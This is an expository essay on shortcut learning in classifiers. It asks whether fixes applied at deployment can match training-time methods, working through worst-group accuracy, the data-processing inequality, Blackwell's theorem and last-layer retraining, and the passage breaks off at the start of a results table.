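# Whether deployment-time shortcut mitigation can match training-time methods: the information-theoretic argument and its assumptions

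## Shortcuts and the two moments at which they can be fixed

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several categories, and the correct category is the input's label. A shortcut is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but might not do so at test time, when the model is used on new data. Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) until it makes few errors on average over a large set of labelled examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation. This procedure does not favour features that will still predict the label on new data over features that predict it only in the training data. For example, if most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier can identify most of the cows by detecting grass, but it may then miss a cow on a beach.

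A developer can address shortcuts at training time or at deployment time. A training-time method uses the labelled training data, before or during training, to keep the model from depending on the shortcut. A deployment-time method corrects a trained model without its labelled training data, and may or may not change its weights. People who use a model trained by someone else usually have only the second option. They may well need it, because shortcuts in a large pre-trained model can spread to many applications, a risk that *SHORTKIT-ML* describes for medical imaging.

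One argument holds that fixing shortcuts at deployment can never work better than fixing them during training, because a trained model holds no more information than its training data. To judge this argument, we need to know what each method may use and what counts as good performance when the test data differ from the training data, which is the only case where shortcuts do harm.

### Shortcuts, core features and distribution shift

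In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. The word now often means the feature that such a rule relies on. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. More careful fitting would not have helped, because a rule based on location and a rule based on shape both fit every training image, and the training data alone give no reason to prefer shape.

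A core feature, unlike a shortcut, is one whose relation to the label people assume will stay the same at test time. Which features are core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. If the task is to name the kind of bird, the bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. If the task is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the roles swap.

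A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the training data and the one behind the inputs in deployment. A theory has to fix which shifts it allows, and Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, allow exactly one kind. They write Y for the label, S for the shortcut and X_Y for the label-relevant content of a text X, which plays the part of the core feature. The distribution then factors as

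P(Y) · P(S | Y) · P(X_Y | Y) · P(X | X_Y, S).

At test time, the second factor, how often each shortcut value occurs with each label, can change arbitrarily. The other three stay as they were in training: the share of each label, the distribution of core content for each label, and the way texts express content and shortcut. Matton and colleagues also require every combination of label and shortcut value to occur in training. A predictor is shortcut-invariant if its expected loss is the same under every distribution in this family. Under these assumptions, the best such predictor outputs the probability of the label given only the label-relevant content.

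Real shifts are seldom this clean, but shortcuts still do harm in them, as a radiology study shows. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The hospital was also easy to detect from the image, and a separate network identified it more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia model trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from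 the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

A drop like that could have other causes, since patients and equipment also vary between hospitals. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two sites. A model trained with equal rates did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. One trained with a tenfold difference between the sites did better than the balanced model on home data, but not in Indiana. They acknowledge that they could not fully assess other hospital-specific factors, but the experiment is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a shortcut.

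The standard case in text comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset for this task, negation words are more common in contradictions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never". This means the odds of a contradiction are almost three times as high when the word is present, although people also use "never" in sentences that contradict nothing.

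A correlation in the data does not show that a model depends on it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for dependence directly by using a language model to edit a cue out of a sentence pair while keeping the meaning, then measuring whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. They found that models trained on the same data can differ in whether they use a shortcut. BERT, a widely used language model, exploited cues for contradiction, but RoBERTa, a close relative that they trained on the same sentence pairs, did not.

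### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide all of this. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. MultiNLI has six groups because each of its three labels can occur with or without a negation word. The smallest group, pairs where the second sentence follows from the first despite a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. After ordinary training, BERT's test accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group. The gap was wider on Waterbirds, an image benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues made by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. Average accuracy there was 97.3%, and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Only 56 of the 4,795 training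 images show a waterbird on land.

Worst-group accuracy matters even to someone with no special interest in rare groups, because it is a lower bound on accuracy under any shift that changes only how often each shortcut value occurs with each label, including a complete reversal. Such a shift mixes the same groups in new proportions, so overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies and cannot fall below the lowest of them.

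### The main training-time methods

The simplest remedy is to balance the data. Reweighting makes examples from rare groups count for more in the training loss, and subsampling discards examples from common groups until all groups are the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) that balancing matched the best specialised methods of the time. The choice between the two methods matters, though. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports experiments in which adding parameters to already very large networks raised worst-group error under reweighting but lowered it under subsampling.

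Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the training loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that it needs regularisation, meaning anything that stops the network from fitting its training set perfectly, because a perfect fit leaves no worst-off group to improve. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group in MultiNLI, against 66.0% for ordinary training also stopped early.

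Invariance penalties need a different kind of extra information, namely training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, across which the shortcut varies in strength. The best-known version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), tries to learn an internal representation of the input on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows with any departure from this condition. If the shortcut is equally strong everywhere, the penalty doesn't discourage the model from using it, which is why *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, deliberately varies the shortcut's strength across its training sets.

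Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training examples with the shortcut changed and the label kept the same. For a model that predicts occupations from biographies, this could mean adding a copy of an attorney's biography with the names and pronouns switched to another gender.

All of these methods train or retrain a model. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, regard the computation needed for retraining as unavoidable in such methods and give it as a reason to work on fixed models. Most of the field, though, works on the dataset or the model. The 2024 survey's overview lists more than sixty such mitigation methods and three that act at inference time, when the model is answering queries.

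### What each side can use

| Resource | Training-time methods | Deployment-time methods |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled training data | yes | no |
| Group labels for the training data | sometimes | no |
| Model weights | yes | sometimes |
| Compute for training | yes, often a lot | usually little or none |
| Output probabilities | yes | often |
| Output labels | yes | yes |
| Test batch | not normally | sometimes |
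| Auxiliary model | sometimes | sometimes |
| Human knowledge of the shortcut | often | often |

Group labels record which shortcut value each training example has. They can be expensive because someone usually has to annotate the examples. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more in model selection, when a developer chooses among trained models, than in training.

At deployment, people can have different levels of access to a model. Someone who holds the weights can suppress some of the internal features of a frozen model (a trained model whose weights stay as they are). Someone who sees only output probabilities can still edit an input and measure how far the prediction moves, while someone who sees only output labels can tell only whether the answer flips. These differences matter in practice. For example, one of the methods of Matton and colleagues needs the probability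 that a language model assigns to a whole text, and they note that models available only through an interface may not supply it.

A test batch is a set of unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution, which can show what the new inputs look like. It is the only resource in the table that naturally belongs to deployment-time repair, because those inputs usually do not exist yet at training time.

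Both training-time and deployment-time methods can use auxiliary models and human knowledge. Matton and colleagues assume that the user already knows what the shortcut is and what values it can take, and they use a second language model to edit it. Counterfactual data augmentation needs the same knowledge and the same edits, but it trains the model on the results. Using an auxiliary model can also make a method depend indirectly on labelled data. Achara and colleagues intervene inside a frozen vision model, weakening its response to image regions tied to the shortcut and strengthening its response to regions tied to the task. To find those regions, they compare it with two further models, which they trained on labelled images roughly balanced by the sensitive attribute (the possible shortcut, such as a patient's sex).

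One borderline case is retraining only the last layer of a network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) do this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a small labelled set in which all groups are equally common. It can work because the earlier layers often still represent the core feature. If the small set is new, this is a deployment-time method, since it doesn't use the original training data. But it adds new labels, and an argument about how much information a trained model holds doesn't apply to information added later. Its success is therefore little evidence about whether repairs without labels can work. If the examples come from the original training set, last-layer retraining is a training-time method, even though it runs at the end. Ravuru and Srivastava's version is a training-time method because it finds its groups by running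 automatic checks for each cue over the training data.

The second case is a small adapter trained after deployment, as in Shortcut Guardrail. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The table separates methods by whether they have access to the labelled training data. An adapter that learns only from unlabelled deployment inputs does not, so it counts as a deployment-time method even though it involves training. It requires access to the model's weights and some compute.

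### An example with two features

Suppose the label is 0 or 1, each half of the time. A core feature C, also 0 or 1, agrees with the label 80% of the time in both training and test. A shortcut S agrees with the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time at test. C and S are independent given the label, so their errors are independent too.

In training, seeing S multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and seeing C multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Because C and S are independent given the label, these factors multiply. When C and S agree, the odds of their shared label are 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favor of the label S points to, a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. The best predictor for the training distribution therefore always chooses the label S points to, and C affects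 only its confidence.

At test time the factor for S becomes 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so S is now evidence for the opposite label, and is as strong as it was in training. The best predictor for the test distribution reverses S and again overrules C when C conflicts with the reversed S. Every input falls into one of four cases, and each rule's accuracy is the total share of inputs in the cases it gets right.

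| Features that match the label | Share in training | Share at test | Follow S | Use C alone | Reverse S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 8% | right | right | wrong |
| S only | 18% | 2% | right | wrong | wrong |
| C only | 8% | 72% | wrong | right | right |
| Neither | 2% | 18% | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Accuracy in training** | | | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| **Accuracy at test** | | | 10% | 80% | 90% |

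With perfect ordinary training, accuracy falls from 90% on the training distribution to 10% on the test distribution. The shortcut-invariant choice, using C alone, gives 80% on both. Its worst-group accuracy is also 80%, since C is right equally often in every group. No rule can have a higher worst-group accuracy, because among inputs that share a value of S, only C can separate the two labels, and C cannot get both labels right more than 80% of the time. Reversing S scores higher on this test distribution, but both reversing and following S have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

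The accuracy lost by ignoring S depends on the shift. If S agrees with the label a fraction q of the time at test, predicting the label from S gives accuracy q, and predicting the opposite gives 1 − q. Using C alone is the best rule when q is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, S carries more information about the label than C does, either by usually agreeing with it or by usually disagreeing, and the invariant predictor leaves some of that information unused.

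Arjovsky and colleagues created almost the same situation with images. In their Colored MNIST task, a network must predict whether a handwritten digit is below five. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time. Its colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. A network with ordinary training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% at test. With the invariance penalty it scored 66.9% at test, where a perfect predictor that ignored colour would have reached 75%. These results don't match the ideal figures exactly, but accuracy under ordinary training fell by about as much as the arithmetic predicts.

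A repair in this example could aim for 80% or 90% accuracy, and the two targets require different knowledge. Reaching 80% requires knowing that S is the shortcut. The training data don't reveal this, because they contain one feature that is right 80% of the time and another, S, that is right 90% of the time, with no sign that S will fail. Reaching 90% requires knowing that S has reversed, which no amount of labelled data from the training distribution can establish.

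## The information-theoretic argument

The argument against repair at deployment is that someone who repairs a trained model has only what training produced, and so seems to start with less information than the developer, who had the labelled data. Part of this argument is a theorem, but the theorem supports only some versions of the conclusion.

### Three claims and who makes them

"Repair can never do better than training" could mean any of these:

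- Cannot beat: the best possible deployment-time method does no better than the best possible training-time method.
- Cannot equal: the best possible deployment-time method does strictly worse than the best possible training-time method.
- Do not beat today: existing deployment-time methods do no better than existing training-time methods.

A proof could settle either claim about the best possible methods, but the claim about today's methods needs experiments. It doesn't follow from the other two, because existing training-time methods may fall well short of the best possible one.

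Some work on deployment-time repair involves none of these claims. *Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Shortcut Guardrail, which repairs a language model with a small adapter. The method uses gradients to find the words that most affect the biased model's predictions, then trains the adapter to keep the model's internal representation of a text similar whether or not a given word is present. Li and colleagues report that the repaired model has higher overall and worst-group accuracy under distribution shift than the unrepaired model. Because the comparison is with an unrepaired model, it leaves all three claims open. Neither the abstract nor the summary on a co-author's website contains an information-theoretic argument or a limit on what repair can achieve.

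A revised version of the paper may count against the claim about today's methods. According to PulseAugur's *New framework mitigates AI model shortcuts at deployment time*, Shortcut Guardrail matches or exceeds training-time baselines on various language tasks, but this source is an AI-generated summary and therefore weak evidence.

Matton and colleagues come closest to claiming that deployment-time mitigation cannot equal training-time methods. Their repair queries the frozen model on several edited copies of a text, one for each value of the shortcut, and takes a weighted average of the answers. The best weights depend on the training distribution, and they state that in general nobody can determine them from the trained model and unlabelled test data alone. But they also prove that, under further assumptions, the model's own probabilities supply the weights, and the repair then equals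 the best shortcut-invariant predictor. In some of their experiments, the repair did better than a reference model fine-tuned on balanced data, which is evidence against the claim that today's deployment-time methods fall short of training-time ones.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves a result about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. For some families of tasks, repairing a corrupted model is no more efficient than learning the task again from random labelled examples. The theorem assumes that the repairer can query the model but cannot see inside it. The proof uses functions with no structure, where the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other. Querying the model then only collects more labelled examples, and no number of them helps with a new input. The paper cites a similar result by Christiano and colleagues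 for repairers who can see the weights. Together, these results show that a trained model can be useless to a repairer in the worst case. Shortcuts are usually easier to repair, because a core feature relates many inputs to their labels in the same way.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If the variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

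H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

It is never negative, and it is symmetric, so Y reduces uncertainty about X by as much as X reduces uncertainty about Y. (Sudan and Kim (2006), in *Transmission of Information*, give the same quantities as sums over the joint distribution.)

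In the two-feature example, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. S agrees with the label 90% of the time in training. Knowing S leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so S carries 0.53 bits of information about it. C agrees with the label 80% of the time and carries 0.28 bits.

C and S agree on 74% of the training inputs, where odds of 36 to 1 leave 0.18 bits of uncertainty about the label. They disagree on the other 26%, where odds of 9 to 4 leave 0.89 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.89, or about 0.36 bits, so C and S together carry about 0.64 bits of information about the label.

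With perfect ordinary training, the model's hard output (its predicted label without a probability) is a copy of S and carries 0.53 bits, about a tenth of a bit less than the input.

### The data-processing inequality

The argument about repair involves four variables. T is the target rule, the rule that a model ought to follow at test time. D is the labelled training data, W is the trained weights, and W′ is the repaired weights. They form a chain:

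T → D → W → W′.

The arrows mean that the variables form a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Training has access to the target rule only through the data, and the repairer sees only the trained weights. Xie's *Data-processing, Fano* gives an example with the same structure, in which someone repeatedly tosses a bent coin with an unknown probability of heads and someone else computes the average of the tosses.

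Mutual information is defined only between random variables, so the argument has to treat the target rule as random, with a prior probability for each candidate rule.

The data-processing inequality applies to any Markov chain U → V → Z, and reads

I(U; Z) ≤ I(U; V).

The proof is short. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, derives it from the chain rule for mutual information, which splits the information in a pair of variables into what one of them carries and what the other adds. There are two ways to split the pair (V, Z):

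I(U; V, Z) = I(U; V) + I(U; Z | V)

I(U; V, Z) = I(U; Z) + I(U; V | Z)

The term I(U; Z | V) is what Z adds about U for someone who already knows V. In a Markov chain this is zero, because Z depends on U only through V. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(U; V) = I(U; Z) + I(U; V | Z).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(U; V) is at least as large as I(U; Z), which completes the proof.

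Applying the inequality first to T → D → W and then to T → W → W′ gives

I(T; D) ≥ I(T; W) ≥ I(T; W′).

The repaired weights carry no more information about the target rule than the trained weights do, and the trained weights carry no more than the training data.

The proof also gives the exact size of each loss. Training loses I(T; D | W), the information the data could still add about the target rule once the weights are known. If this is zero, W is sufficient for T. Tulsiani's example of a sufficient summary is the number of heads in a sequence of coin tosses, when the question is which of two coins someone tossed. The order of the tosses is irrelevant to that question, so the count is sufficient even though it discards most of the information in the sequence. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 10 bits of entropy, while the number of heads has about 2.7. Likewise, a model can hold far less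 information than its training data and still hold everything the data contain about the target rule.

Losing information about the data is sometimes the aim. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) applies the same inequality to rounding a neural network's weights or adding noise to them after training. This limits how much information the final weights can carry about the particular dataset, which the paper treats as a form of regularisation. Its inequality concerns information about D, whereas a repairer needs information about T, and more of one need not mean more of the other.

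Processing may be random, but Bun (2019) notes in *Introduction to Information Complexity* that the randomness has to be independent of everything else. A repairer can therefore toss coins and stay within the chain, but not ask a radiologist which image regions matter, because the radiologist's answer depends on the target rule and did not come through the weights. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a theorem that adding a second source to a first never lowers the information they carry together. So if the repairer has the weights and something new, N, then I(T; W, N) is at least I(T; W), and it may exceed I(T; D).

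The other condition is that D must include everything that shaped the weights. Many models start from weights that another organisation trained on a huge collection of text or images. If D means only the labelled examples for the final task, the weights can contain information about the target rule that D lacks, and the inequality does not apply.

### The chain from label to output

A second chain looks similar and leads to a stronger-sounding conclusion. For a single input X with label Y, a trained model produces an output Ŷ, which gives

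Y → X → Ŷ.

The output cannot carry more information about the label than the input does. In the two-feature example, the input carries 0.64 bits and the hard output carries 0.53. A fix that uses only the hard output is a further processing step, so its result cannot carry more than 0.53 bits either. Such a fix can only keep the model's answer, reverse it, or randomise it. None of these options uses C or has a worst-group accuracy above 50%.

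Many deployment-time methods can recover information missing from the model's output because they process the input again, or edit it and query the model on the result. Their answers depend on both X and Ŷ, so their ceiling is the 0.64 bits in the input. In the example, such a fix can report C.

Output probabilities would be enough here, even without the input. A perfectly trained model assigns label 1 a probability of 97%, 69%, 31% or 3%, one for each combination of C and S. A repairer who knows which combination each probability corresponds to can predict label 1 at 97% and 31%, and label 0 at 69% and 3%. This rule follows C exactly and is right 80% of the time, however S behaves.

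The chain from the target rule still applies to a fix that sees the input again. An input carries information about its own label, but the repairer also has to decide how to turn inputs into labels. If the repairer works out that rule from the weights alone, then the rule is one more link after W and carries no more information about T than W does. (A batch of test inputs can be different, because it may reveal something about the shift.)

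### Why bits are not accuracy

Even the correct chain concerns information, but people who deploy a model want correct predictions. At test time in the example, S agrees with the label only 10% of the time, and so does the model's hard output. That output still carries 0.53 bits about the label, because a prediction that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. The rule that uses C alone is right 80% of the time but carries only 0.28 bits, so ranking the two by mutual information would put the less accurate one first.

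Mutual information does limit accuracy. Under Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, the binary entropy of a predictor's error rate on a two-valued label is at least the uncertainty about the label that remains given the predictor's inputs. C and S together leave 0.36 bits of uncertainty, so no predictor that uses only them can have an error rate below about 7%. The best such predictor errs 10% of the time, so the bound is correct but loose. It limits how accurate the best predictor can be, but it doesn't show which of two particular predictors is more accurate.

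Extra information can also fail to improve a decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, has an exercise about a test that is right 75% of the time. A second, independent run of the test raises the information about the true state from 0.19 to 0.33 bits. But someone guessing the state is right 75% of the time with either one result or two, because a second result that agrees with the first leaves the guess unchanged, and one that disagrees makes both states equally likely. In training, C likewise adds a tenth of a bit to S without improving accuracy.

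The signal with more information can even be the worse one to have. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, and two actions. One action pays 1 in state 1, the other pays 1 in state 2, and neither pays anything in state 0. Signal A carries 0.31 bits about the state and signal B carries 0.66, but the best expected payoff is 1/2 for someone who sees A and only 3/8 for someone who sees B. B is good at recognising state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference, while A is better at recognising state 1.

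### Blackwell's ordering

David Blackwell's work of the early 1950s compares signals by what people can achieve with them. In his terms an experiment is any source of evidence whose results have a different probability distribution for each possible state of the world. A garbling of an experiment is what remains after someone processes its result, possibly adding independent noise. Blackwell's theorem, as Rauh and colleagues state it, is that these two conditions are equivalent:

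- For every payoff and every prior distribution over the states, the best use of experiment E is worth at least as much as the best use of experiment F.
- F is a garbling of E.

A simulation is enough to show that the second condition implies the first. Suppose that F is a garbling of E. A person who sees the result of E can garble it to produce a result of F, then apply any decision rule that works for F. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes this as drawing a synthetic result of F. The expected payoff is the same as with F itself, and a different rule may do better. A person who sees only the result of F generally can't simulate E, because "a garbling cannot restore what it discards". Proving that the first condition implies the second is much harder, but the argument about repair doesn't need that direction.

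For shortcuts, the unknown state is the target rule T, and the training data D are an experiment about it. Ordinary training turns D into W, perhaps with the help of random numbers, so W is a garbling of D. Let L(T, f) be the loss of a predictor f when the target rule is T. Then

min over δ of E[L(T, δ(D))] ≤ min over ρ of E[L(T, ρ(W))],

where δ ranges over all ways of turning the data into a predictor and ρ over all ways of turning the trained weights into one. Training in the ordinary way and then applying ρ is itself one of the options for δ, so the minimum on the left is over a larger set.

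The simulation argument improves on the data-processing inequality because it applies directly to losses, with no need to convert bits into accuracy, and doesn't depend on a prior. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) defines a decision rule's risk profile as its expected loss in each possible state. The simulation reproduces the whole risk profile, because training and then applying ρ gives the same distribution over predictors under every target rule. The developer can therefore match any repair on average loss, worst-case loss or worst-group accuracy.

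### How much is true by definition

A developer who holds the training data can train the model normally and then apply any fix that a repairer could make to the weights at deployment. If ordinary training followed by a fix counts as a training-time method, the training-time class contains the deployment-time class, so the best deployment-time method cannot beat the best training-time method. This follows from the definition, without information theory, and it holds for any loss, any kind of model and any amount of computation that covers both ordinary training and the fix.

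This makes the claim secure but rather uninformative. The best training-time method might be a deployment-time fix that the developer applies, in which case there would be no reason to balance the data, add a penalty or retrain anything. A company can't use the claim to determine whether retraining its model or repairing it would work better.

The wide definition is also open to dispute, because "training-time methods" usually means methods that use the labelled data against the shortcut, such as balancing or group DRO. Ordinary training followed by a fix does not use the labels this way. If the training-time class excludes this combination, the claim that deployment-time methods cannot beat training-time methods becomes a substantive one about particular methods, and the simulation no longer proves it. For example, if training-time methods must produce one small network that answers each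 query in a single pass, a deployment-time method that runs that network on several edited inputs could compute predictions that no single pass of such a network can express.

The claim that deployment-time methods "cannot equal" training-time methods does not follow from either definition alone, because even if one set of methods contains the other, the best method in the larger set may also belong to the smaller one.

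### The four premises

The full argument, from "a trained model holds no more information than its data" to "repair is always second best", needs four premises:

1. Training loses something relevant to the target.
2. Nothing new arrives at deployment.
3. Both sides are judged on the same known target.
4. The training-time learner uses its information optimally, with unlimited computation.

The chain depends on premise 2. A test batch, an editing model or a person who recognises the shortcut can each break it, unless the developer had the same resource during training. The new source, such as a small test batch, could help even if it is a far poorer guide to the target rule than the training data. The 2022 lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* include a case with two noisy measurements of one unknown quantity, where the second has twice the noise variance of the first.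 On its own, the noisier measurement is a garbling of the better one, but it still adds information if their errors are independent. When the quantity has a prior variance of 1 and the better measurement has a noise variance of 1, adding the second measurement lowers the remaining variance from 0.5 to 0.4. With a test batch, the comparison is between D alone and the combination of W and the batch. In general neither is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the problem.

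The argument needs Premise 3 because the training data cannot supply the target. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates a known result that shortcuts cannot in general be identified without side information, because two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature is stable. The two-feature example is such a case. Suppose T specifies only whether S or C will fail, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The training data then carry zero bits about T, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 ≥ 0 and gives the developer no advantage over the repairer. Whoever learns the answer from another source will do better.

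Alavi gets the missing knowledge from edits that change a suspected shortcut but leave the label correct. Even after someone has determined that C is the core feature, the model must still learn from the data how C relates to the label. The information-theoretic argument is persuasive for this part of the target.

Repair and training also need to be judged by the same measure, because the choice of measure can change which one does better. In the example, a repairer who reverses S has higher accuracy on the test distribution than a developer who uses C alone, but lower worst-group accuracy.

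Premise 4 is implicit in the phrase "best possible". Blackwell's theorem compares the best use of one experiment with the best use of another, and *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) notes that the best use requires the agent to know or estimate both the prior over the states and how the signal depends on the state. Ordinary training doesn't do this. In the example, a developer who has all the data and minimises average training error gets 10% at test, even if someone has mentioned that S is the shortcut. A repairer who acts on the same hint can get 80% from the output probabilities. The simulation shows that the developer can catch up by applying the repairer's fix, but a developer who doesn't apply it has no guarantee of doing as well. Without premise 4, the argument implies nothing about the methods people actually use.

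Given premises 2 to 4, deployment-time methods cannot outperform training-time methods, but they may still match them. Let R(D) be the lowest expected loss that any method can reach from the data, and R(W) the lowest that any method can reach from the trained weights. The simulation gives R(D) ≤ R(W). If a method can compute an optimal rule from W, the two are equal and "cannot equal" is false. Otherwise, R(W) is strictly larger and "cannot equal" is true. Premise 1 determines which case holds, provided "relevant" means relevant to the loss in question.

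That qualification matters because losing the same information can be harmful for one purpose but not another. Suppose the data reveal that C agrees with the label 80% of the time, but the weights preserve only the fact that C agrees more often than not. A repairer who knows C is the core feature will follow C and reach 80% accuracy, the same as a developer with all the data. But the repairer cannot tell how likely each prediction is to be right, and so will do worse on any loss that scores probabilities. For accuracy alone, premise 1 fails only if the trained weights still contain the core feature in a form that someone can use, and neither theorem establishes whether the weights of real networks do.

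## What a trained model keeps

Experiments suggest that real networks lose less of the core feature than their poor worst-group accuracy implies, but that the loss varies a lot with the network, its pretraining and the strength of the shortcut.

### When the bound becomes an equality

Let K be the core rule, meaning the way the core features relate to the label. This is the part of the target rule that training data can teach. The trained weights W are sufficient for K if

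P(D | W, K) = P(D | W).

Given the weights, each possible training set D has the same probability under every core rule. In the coin example, someone who knows only that ten tosses gave seven heads can write seven heads and three tails in random order. The result has the same distribution as the real sequence, whichever coin produced it.

A repairer with sufficient weights could likewise draw a synthetic training set from P(D | W) and apply any training-time method to it. Under every core rule, the synthetic set has the same distribution as the real one, so the method has the same expected loss. The lowest loss reachable from the weights, R(W), is therefore no higher than R(D), the lowest reachable from the data. By the simulation argument, R(D) ≤ R(W), so R(W) = R(D). This assumes that both sides know which features are core, and that the loss depends on the target only through the core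 rule. The data-processing inequality also becomes an equality when the weights are sufficient, with I(K; W) = I(K; D).

Nobody can compute P(D | W) for a neural network, and real networks are probably never exactly sufficient. But a repairer needs only one predictor as good as the best the data allow, and if the weights fall short of that, how far they fall short matters more than whether they do. Kirichenko and colleagues use "sufficient" in their paper's title in the everyday sense, meaning that retraining the last layer gives results good enough to rival specialised methods.

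### Log-odds and hard labels

A model can also hold the core rule in a form that some repairers can reach and others can't. In the two-feature example, S multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 9, and C by 4. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a perfectly trained model's log-odds for label 1 are

±2.20 (from S) ± 1.39 (from C),

with a plus sign when the feature points to label 1 and a minus sign when it points to label 0.

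| S points to | C points to | Log-odds | Log-odds without S | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +3.58 | +1.39 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.81 | −1.39 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.81 | +1.39 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −3.58 | −1.39 | 0 |

Suppose a repairer sees the log-odds and can recognise S in an input, but has no labels. Among inputs where S points to label 1, the model's output is always 3.58 or 0.81. Their midpoint, 2.20, is the contribution of S. Subtracting it leaves ±1.39, which corresponds to probabilities of 80% and 20%. This recovers the best shortcut-invariant predictor, including its probabilities, so in this example a developer with all the training data could do no better, whichever loss is used to measure performance.

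A repairer who sees only hard labels, which simply copy S, gets nothing of the kind. Editing the input doesn't help, because changing S always flips the label and changing C never does, however many queries the repairer makes. Once the repairer removes the effect of S, the remaining output is constant and its accuracy is 50%. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the access differs. (The binary features make this starker than it would usually be. If S could be faint or ambiguous in some inputs, C would decide the label in those, and enough queries would reveal its influence.)

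Real networks need not add up their evidence exactly, but at least one does so approximately. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, in a network trained on Waterbirds, the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone closely approximated the output for the composite picture.

They also tested the network on birds against a plain grey background, without changing any weights. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Even a network whose training set contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but the ordinary backgrounds were overriding that ability.

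### Retraining the last layer

Three papers from 2022, two of which share authors, found that changing only a network's last layer recovers much of the robustness lost to shortcuts. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out labelled data with groups of equal size. They also tried drawing the balanced data from the original training set.

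Besides Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they used CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is any mention of certain identity groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | New last layer, training data | New last layer, held-out data | Group DRO |
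|---|---|---|---|---|
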